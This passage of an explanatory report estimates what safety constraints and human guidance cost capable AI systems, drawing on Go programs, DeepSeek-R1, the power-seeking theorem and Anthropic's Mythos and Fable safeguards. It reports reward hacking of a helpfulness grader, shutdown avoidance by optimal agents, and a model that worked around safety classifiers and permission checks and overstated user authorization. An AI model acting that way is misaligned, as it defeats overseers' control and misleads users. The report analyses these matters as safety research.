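| At first | Weaker than the human-trained player |
| Within 24 hours | Beats the human-trained player |
| 36 hours | Outperforms AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| 72 hours | Beats AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 |
| 40 days, with a larger network | Beats AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11 |

The human-trained player still predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, even after AlphaGo Zero had become the stronger player. This suggests that AlphaGo Zero had found a different way to play. But the human-trained player only imitated, while AlphaGo Zero practised, so the fact that AlphaGo Zero became stronger mostly shows the value of practice.

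AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used the same basic algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but added human games and hand-made descriptions of the board. It had beaten the strongest human professionals 60–0 online but lost heavily to AlphaGo Zero. That loss may partly reflect differences in how long or how well each program had trained, so it doesn't isolate the effect of human knowledge.

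Human knowledge could clearly have helped AlphaGo Zero early in training. Beginners at Go soon learn about "ladders", a simple capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. It also rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually played previously unknown variations more often.

KataGo learned with a similar method and plays far above human level, yet its developers could still improve it with positions with rings of stones that people had written by hand or found in online games. This human guidance was valuable even though advice about ordinary openings was probably worthless to KataGo by then. Guidance seems to lose its value in some areas before others, so a system's average strength doesn't reliably show whether people can still teach it something.

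### DeepSeek's experience with guiding each step

For language models, the closest counterpart to human Go games is human guidance on how to reason. One form of this guidance, process supervision, improved the selection of correct solutions in mathematics in 2023. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes why the Chinese company DeepSeek tried process supervision in training its reasoning models and then set it aside.

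The paper gives three reasons against grading individual reasoning steps. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps by hand. Third, using a model to grade steps makes reward hacking more likely, and retraining that model takes more computation and complicates the process.

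DeepSeek observed this kind of hacking with a different grader, which scored helpfulness. The helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. The company therefore used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final training stage.

This is consistent with the 2023 result, which used a step grader to choose among finished answers. Guo and colleagues agree that step graders are good at that, but in their own large-scale training the benefits didn't justify the extra computation. They describe these as failed attempts, give no measured comparison, and state that the failures don't prove the method can't work.

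The researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might prevent a model from finding better ones, so they instead rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make DeepSeek-R1, the company started again from the same base model and first trained it on thousands of examples of more conversational, human-like reasoning.

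| Test | R1-Zero | After the examples | After reinforcement learning on reasoning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| Instruction following (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

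The drop from 77.9 to 59.0 on the AIME may overstate how much human-like reasoning hurts performance, because the model that scored 59.0 hadn't yet had any reinforcement learning. In the next column, which is a fairer comparison, the model that began with human-like examples is worse than R1-Zero at mathematics and science but better at programming, and much better at following instructions. R1-Zero also trained for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80 on the same number of chips, so shorter training may explain some of the losses.

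In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek tested one form of guidance separately on a model with 7 billion parameters. To stop the model from mixing languages, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the model's reasoning that were in the intended language. This kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. DeepSeek kept the reward because it made the reasoning easier for people to read. A human preference about method therefore slightly lowered measured performance, though only in a small model.

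### Human advice in 2026

More recent evidence suggests that human advice about method is losing value but still has some. Anthropic took 129 moments from early 2026 when its researchers, working with Claude, took what turned out to be a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

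In those cases, the researchers had chosen badly. In 127 others, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If a model won 64 per cent of the cases where researchers had chosen badly, as Mythos Preview did, it would win more than half of all comparisons only if researchers chose badly more than about two thirds of the time. On this evidence, a system that ignored researchers' advice in early 2026 would often have done worse, although the judge was from the same family of models and may be biased.

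OpenAI's study of beneficial traits rewarded some methods of working. It is weaker evidence that such guidance still helps, because it doesn't separate the effect of the rewards on capability from the effect of the new conversations.

### Information and compulsion

Guidance improves a system's results when it contains information that the system lacks. For example, suppose a system and a person each estimate how well a method will work, and their errors are independent and average zero. The system's average squared error is v, and the person's is 1. The system can lower its error to v/(1 + v) by combining the two estimates and giving the person's a weight of v/(1 + v). If a rule instead forces it to weight both estimates equally, the error is (1 + v)/4.

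| Error of the system alone (v) | With advice weighted by its accuracy | With equal weight required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.25 |

When the system is only as accurate as the person, the person's advice halves its error. When its error is a hundredth of the person's, using the advice well lowers its error by only 1 per cent, while being forced to give the advice equal weight makes its error 25 times as large. Forced equal weighting starts to hurt once the system's error falls below a third of the person's. So advice that helped a weak system can make a strong one worse if it isn't free to discount the advice.

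How independent a person's errors are from the system's matters as much as how large they are. If the person makes all the system's mistakes and some of their own, their advice is worthless even if they are nearly as accurate as the system. Amateur Go players are far worse than KataGo overall, but their advice can still be useful because they don't share its mistake about rings.

### Judgments of method and judgments of what people want

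The rules of Go determine who won, so a program can find out how good a move is without asking anyone. Most tasks that people give to AI systems have no such rules. For these tasks, a system also needs information about what people want, which a stronger search doesn't supply.

Suppose a system plans shifts for nurses, who would prefer either fewer nights or fewer weekends. The kind of rota they prefer is worth 10 to them, and the other kind is worth 6. If the system has no idea which they prefer and guesses, it averages 8. If it asks them, it gets 10. If better search doubles the value of both rotas, guessing averages 16 and asking gets 20. The nurses' answer is now worth 4 instead of 2, because the system can do more with it.

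No experiment has tested this on a system that outperforms people at most tasks, but current practice is consistent with it. Guo and colleagues used no human examples for tasks where a program could check the answer, but still used human-annotated data for tasks where it couldn't, such as writing. Anthropic reports that its engineers now give Claude a goal and no longer need to specify the method, while large gaps remain in Claude's judgment about which goals to choose.

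A very capable system might learn to predict people's wishes too. If it could guess the nurses' preference correctly 95 per cent of the time, it would achieve 19.6 without asking, and their answer would add only 0.4. It would have to base that prediction on evidence about people, such as their past choices and complaints, so human judgments would still matter, though the system would receive them earlier and less directly.

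People can also know what they want but be unable to tell whether a plan provides it. Nurses can see that a rota gives them fewer weekend shifts but may not notice that it leaves a ward short of staff in a rare emergency. Their approval would then be a faulty proxy for what they want. As plans become harder to check, nurses' approval of a finished plan may become nearly as uninformative as their advice on how to make it, even though they still want a safe ward.

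Many safety constraints mix advice with preference. A hospital's rule against running untested software on its live systems is partly advice about avoiding crashes. A system that could predict exactly what the software would do wouldn't need that advice. But the rule also lets the hospital's staff see the test results for themselves. They could reasonably keep the rule as long as they had no other way to check the system's predictions, even if every prediction so far had been right.

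## How much a constraint costs a very strong optimizer

The subset argument is compatible with a safety constraint making an ideal optimizer lose none of its performance or nearly all of it. The loss depends on how rare the best policies are and whether they violate the constraint.

### One million policies

Suppose an ideal optimizer chooses among one million policies, and a rule forbids 99 per cent of them at random, leaving 10,000. The figures that follow were calculated for this report, not measured on any AI system, and compare three possible distributions of scores. Uniform scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Exponential scores average 1 and have no maximum, and each extra point makes a policy about 2.7 times as rare. Pareto scores with a tail index of 2 start at 1 and have the longest tail, because doubling the score makes a policy only four times as rare.

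| Spread of scores | Expected best of 1,000,000 | Expected best of 10,000 | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.999999 | 0.9999 | 0.01% |
| Exponential | 14.4 | 9.8 | 32% |
| Pareto, tail index 2 | 1,772 | 177 | 90% |

A random ban on nearly all policies barely lowers the best remaining score if scores are uniformly distributed, because so many policies score just below 1. If scores follow a Pareto distribution, a few policies are far better than the rest, and the ban probably removes them.

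Adding policies doesn't always make up for a rule that excludes some of them. If the rule leaves a random fraction f of N policies, the expected loss is about (1/f − 1)/N for uniform scores and ln(1/f) for exponential ones, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best Pareto score falls to √f of its previous value. When f = 0.01, increasing N from a million to a trillion shrinks the uniform loss to about one ten-billionth. The exponential loss stays at 4.6, though it falls to 16 per cent of the best score, and the Pareto loss stays at 90 per cent.

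A rule that forbids the best policies can lower the best score much more than one that forbids policies at random. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, a rule against every policy that scores above 0.9 removes only a tenth of the policies but lowers the best score by 0.1. That is about a thousand times the loss from the random ban on 99 per cent of policies. A larger policy set doesn't help, because the rule also forbids any new policy that scores above 0.9.

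A constraint's effect on a very strong optimizer depends on the share of top-scoring policies that are safe, which can differ greatly from the share of all policies that are safe. Suppose a million policies have exponentially distributed scores, and a rule forbids 99 per cent of the best 10,000 but allows all the others. About 99 per cent of the million policies are still available, yet the expected best score is about 9.8, the same as if the rule had forbidden 99 per cent of all policies.

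In practice, whether a rule forbids a policy is likely to be partly related to the policy's score. Suppose policies' scores and danger jointly follow a bell curve, the average score is zero, and a rule forbids every policy of above-average danger. If the correlation ρ between score and danger is zero or positive, the best permitted score approaches √(1 − ρ²) times the best overall score as the number of policies grows. The loss approaches zero at a correlation of 0, 13 per cent at 0.5 and 56 per cent at 0.9. It also approaches zero when the correlation is negative.

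### Would the best policies break safety rules?

There is a mathematical reason to expect that they often would. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. They use Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, and assume the agent follows an optimal policy.

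They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward an agent can collect starting there, and E averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control where it starts, and the fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. If every state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If it can move on to either of two states and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two random rewards.

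The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent can shut down, which puts it in the "off" state forever, or stay on and settle in any of nine other states. It cares only about the reward in the state where it ends up. Whenever "off" has the highest reward, swapping that reward with the reward of any other state makes staying on optimal. If the ten rewards all differ and every arrangement counts equally, shutting down is optimal in a tenth of the arrangements. Turner and colleagues generalize this reasoning to environments where one choice gives the agent all the options another does, up to a relabelling of states, plus some more.

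The result concerns how many reward functions make seeking power optimal, which is a poor guide to how much a ban on seeking power would reduce an agent's reward. Suppose an agent can reach 100 final states without gaining control over other people's computers, and another 1,000 if it does. With independent random rewards, the best final state requires this control about 91 per cent of the time. If rewards are uniform, forbidding the agent to gain control lowers its expected best reward only from 0.999 to 0.990, but the loss would be 32 per cent with exponential rewards and 70 per cent with Pareto rewards.

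Seeking power can also be a detour. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of the possible reward functions, weighted by probability. Similarly, money is useful for most purposes, but someone who already has what they need for their goal would waste time earning more.

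The theorem is also hard to apply to trained AI systems, because they don't follow optimal policies. Turner and colleagues leave the extension to learned policies for future work, and they make no claim about when AI systems might plausibly seek power on a large scale. Some researchers they cite suspect that fears of power-seeking come from imagining AI systems as people. The theorem is a good answer to that suspicion, because its conclusion follows from the structure of the environment and doesn't assume any human-like drive.

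A more serious objection is that developers don't pick reward functions at random. Most of the functions in the count reward arbitrary combinations of states that no company would want. A developer could reward an agent for shutting down when asked, and an optimal agent would then shut down if the reward was large enough. The proportion of all reward functions that favour power may therefore differ from the proportion among those that developers will use.

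The objection about learned policies is somewhat weaker for a very strong optimizer, because such a system comes closer to following an optimal policy. The objection about the choice of reward functions doesn't weaken in the same way, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing its objective whether or not that objective favours power.

There is some evidence that current models break rules to finish their work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. The model sometimes overstated what the user had authorized. Such cases occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses Anthropic monitored, and they served the user's task rather than an independent goal of the model. They suggest that breaking a rule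 sometimes looks useful to a capable model, but they don't show how much better the forbidden route was than the best permitted one.

### Settings that trade safety for capability

Some AI safety researchers argue that any approach to safety will involve settings that trade safety against capability, even if a system has no tendency to seek power. A developer can choose how many of the system's actions need human approval, whether the system gets unrestricted internet access, money and extra computers, and how strictly it must follow laws and social customs. Less restrictive settings let the system do more but also let its mistakes do more damage.

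Testing before release is a less obvious example because some testing improves the product. A developer that cares only about capability would still test until the money would improve the product more if spent elsewhere. Suppose it would stop at 10 per cent of the budget, and that spending a different share lowers the product's score by 0.02 times the square of the difference in percentage points. Spending 12 per cent then lowers the score by 0.08, spending 20 per cent lowers it by 2, and spending 40 per cent lowers it by 18. As with limits on harm, the score falls slightly at first and then much faster as the requirement gets stricter.

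A constraint kept at a fixed setting can also reduce performance by a larger proportion as the system improves. Suppose a task takes an AI system ten hours, and people need another five to approve its steps, so approval makes the task take 50 per cent longer. If the system becomes 100 times as fast, its own work takes six minutes and the whole task takes 5.1 hours, which is 51 times as long as it would take without approval. The supervised system is still faster than before, when the task took 15 hours. But a developer comparing it with an unsupervised rival now has a far stronger reason to drop the approvals.

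The developer could bring the performance loss back to 50 per cent by asking people to approve only one step in 100, but the other 99 would then go unchecked. It might be better to have people approve whole plans, or to use trusted software to pick out the risky steps. Either method could greatly reduce the performance loss without making oversight 100 times weaker, provided that people can understand the plans and the software recognizes the risky steps.

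Every safety method is likely to involve a trade-off, so the existence of one is not a good reason to reject a method. A better reason is that the safe system could not do something important that an unsafe one could, even with unlimited extra time and money. Such a gap is especially serious if the safe system isn't capable enough to help make more powerful systems safe. If there is no such gap, developers are more likely to comply with a method that takes less extra time and money. Enforcement also matters, so a more demanding rule may work better than a less demanding one if outsiders can check whether developers are following it.

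### A cost that changes with capability

The cost of safety may rise and later fall as a technology becomes more powerful. To show this, Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, plots the required investment in safety against the investment in capability. The safety tax is the ratio of the first to the second. At a tax of 10 per cent, a developer that has spent $100 million on capability needs to have spent $10 million on safety.

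Some problems have a lasting solution that takes very few resources to apply. Cotton-Barratt's examples include error-correcting codes, which recover messages from noisy signals, and fire-resistant building materials. Other problems, such as computer security, grow with the technology because each advance gives attackers new openings. Most problems have elements of both. Error-correcting codes still use a little extra capacity in every message, and many individual security flaws have simple, lasting fixes.

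The following figures are invented to illustrate three possible patterns, with spending in millions of dollars.

| Total spent on capability | Safety spending for a lasting solution | For a problem that grows steadily | For a problem with a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 (20%) | 10 (10%) | 1 (1%) |
| 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| 10,000 | 50 (0.5%) | 1,000 (10%) | 500 (5%) |

Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax on a technology to typically rise to a peak and then fall. A technology too weak to do much harm needs little safety work. As it becomes dangerous, developers have to pay for both safety research and the precautions themselves. Once nothing important is left to discover about capability or safety, they pay only for the precautions, and the tax settles at a constant level. He thinks the peak for AI will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

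These taxes measure spending, so they aren't directly comparable with a fall in a benchmark score. But the final level is close to the loss described in the subset argument, because an ideal optimizer needs no research budget and would pay only for precautions that are still necessary once everyone knows the best way to take them. The peak also includes the cost of finding safe policies, which only a limited optimizer has to pay. Safety research could therefore be very expensive for a time even if an ideal optimizer would lose little, and a tax that is low today could still become high later.

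Cotton-Barratt thinks the height of the peak probably matters most for whether developers can agree to pay the tax. How suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and where the tax settles also matter. If a jump in capability raises the required tax from 1 to 30 per cent, as in the last column of the table, a developer that has spent $1 billion on capability and $10 million on safety must spend another $290 million on safety before it can safely continue. A gradual rise to the same level would give it time to plan.

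The size of the tax depends on the level of risk, because more investment can always reduce the risk further. Cotton-Barratt therefore suggests drawing a separate curve for each level. When engineers understand a hazard well, the curves lie close together, and a little more spending greatly reduces the risk. For AI, the curves may be far apart because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A developer that pays a 10 per cent tax might then be taking a tiny risk or an enormous one.

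### The case for a small loss

Many tasks have many good solutions, and some of them are likely to be safe. Suppose each of the 1,000 best policies has only a 1 per cent chance of being safe, and these chances are independent. The probability that none is safe is then about one in 23,000, so the constraint almost certainly lowers an ideal optimizer's score by no more than the difference between the best policy and the thousandth best. If there are one million policies with scores distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, that difference is about 0.001.

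Some people who work on AI safety suspect that for almost any goal and any system that achieves it safely, some unsafe system would achieve more. This may be true, but like the subset argument, it doesn't show how much more.

The loss is most likely to be small where performance has a natural ceiling. A mathematical proof is either valid or not, so a system that takes control of a data centre can't produce a more valid proof than one that doesn't. But the system that takes control might prove theorems that the safe one can't, or prove them sooner. Objectives such as making money or gaining market share have no obvious ceiling, and a few strategies may be far better than the rest.

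The assumption of independence is also easy to doubt. If the 1,000 best plans all work by taking over the same computers, a rule against doing so removes all of them. A large number of good plans therefore provides little reassurance unless they are good for different reasons.

Competition can make a small loss decisive. Suppose two companies bid for a contract and the better bid always wins. If a safety constraint limits one bid to a quality of 0.9999 and the other bid reaches 0.999999, the constrained bid is only about 0.01 per cent worse, but it earns nothing. When companies sell to many customers with different tastes, the same difference in quality would probably have little effect.

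The size of the loss also affects which constraints developers adopt. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a common model in which a developer will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness and chooses the measures that provide the most safety within that limit. A developer prepared to give up 5 per cent would accept a constraint that reduces usefulness by 0.01 per cent and reject one that reduces it by 32 per cent, even if the second prevented more harm. But the essay also notes that developers don't necessarily choose measures by how much safety they provide for the usefulness lost. A company may adopt a precaution that greatly reduces usefulness because a regulator insists on it, or neglect one that has little effect on usefulness because nobody is responsible for it.

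### One model under two levels of safeguards

Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 allow an unusually clean comparison because they are two versions of the same underlying model, released in June 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small group of approved organizations with safeguards lifted in some areas, and Fable 5 went to the public. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detects one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

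Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, whereas training experiments change the model itself. The safeguards are also close to a constraint in the strict sense, because anyone running Mythos 5 could send the same requests to Opus 4.8. An ideal user of Mythos 5 could therefore match anything Fable 5 does.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models has a summary table of both versions' scores on four benchmarks. The September card, for their successors Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, has one clear pair of scores among its capability tests.

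| Benchmark | Version | Mythos | Fable | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 5 | 95.5 | 95.0 | −0.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software engineering) | 5 | 80.3 | 80.0 | −0.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified (everyday computer tasks) | 5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 5 | 88.0 | 84.3 | −3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (science and engineering at the command line) | 5.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | −5.1 |

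On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic also lists 42 per cent for the June models, with 45 per cent in brackets. It doesn't explain the second figure, which may be Mythos 5's score.

Fable never scored higher than Mythos in these comparisons, and the differences on the first three tests are negligible. The loss on Terminal-Bench 2.1 probably came from the safeguards, which intervened in 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's attempts and had Opus 4.8 finish the task. If the two versions did equally well on the other attempts, those with an intervention lost about 18 points on average. Opus 4.8 alone scores 82.7 on the full test, so the safeguards erased about 70 per cent of Mythos 5's advantage over it while affecting only a fifth of the attempts. Mythos 5 may have been especially strong on the affected tasks, or changing models partway through may have disrupted the work.

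Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each Terminal-Bench 4.0 score. If the errors are independent, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to ten points.

In ordinary use, the average loss is probably smaller. Anthropic reports that more than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions never switch to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5. If the other sessions lost 18 points each, as on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the average loss would be less than one point. This estimate assumes that a lost point matters equally in every session, and it leaves out people who stopped using Fable 5 because the safeguards kept interrupting them.

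The loss is much larger for users whose work falls in a restricted area. When Anthropic set the classifiers to block responses instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks. Much like the ban on every score above 0.9, the rule removes the policies that score best on those tasks. A stronger underlying model would therefore not reduce the loss as long as the classifiers kept working.

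The loss in biology is less deliberate. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones, because it wanted to release the stronger model quickly and hadn't yet narrowed the safeguards. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos to those from Opus models about 80 per cent of the time. Much of the loss comes from the difficulty of telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. A better classifier could reduce it by letting honest researchers use the stronger model while still blocking dangerous work.

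In one area, a safeguard might raise performance. The September version passes restricted biology requests to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 51.8 per cent on a set of biology problems that human experts had failed to solve, while Mythos 5.1 scored 44.1 per cent. Sending all these problems to Opus 5 instead of Mythos 5.1 would therefore raise the score by nearly eight points. Anthropic doesn't report Fable 5.1's score on this test, so we don't know whether the safeguards produced such a gain. An ideal user of Mythos 5.1 would send those problems to Opus 5 without being forced to.

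Comparing scores from different reports can suggest a gain that isn't real. On GDP.pdf, a test of answering questions about long professional documents, Mythos 5 scored 72.7 per cent without tools in the June card, and Fable 5 scored 82.7 per cent in the September one. For the September result, Anthropic used a different judge model from the benchmark's usual one, and the two results probably reflect different test conditions, so the ten-point difference does not show that the safeguards improved performance.

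The safeguards also address a different danger from the one Turner and colleagues study. They limit what people can obtain from the model, but they don't directly prevent it from gaining resources or avoiding shutdown to finish a task. To estimate how much a limit on gaining resources lowers performance, a developer could give one model a set of long tasks in a sealed test environment, sometimes allowing it to take extra computers and accounts and sometimes preventing it. The tasks would need to be hard enough that extra resources would help, because a test the model nearly always passes can't reveal a large loss.

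Another way to judge the measured losses is to compare them with the progress between releases. Fable 5.1 scored 13.8 points more on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than Fable 5, which came out 12 weeks earlier. At that rate, the 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 equals about a month of progress. A company a month behind its rivals might consider that a large loss, while one three months ahead could accept it and still have the better public model.
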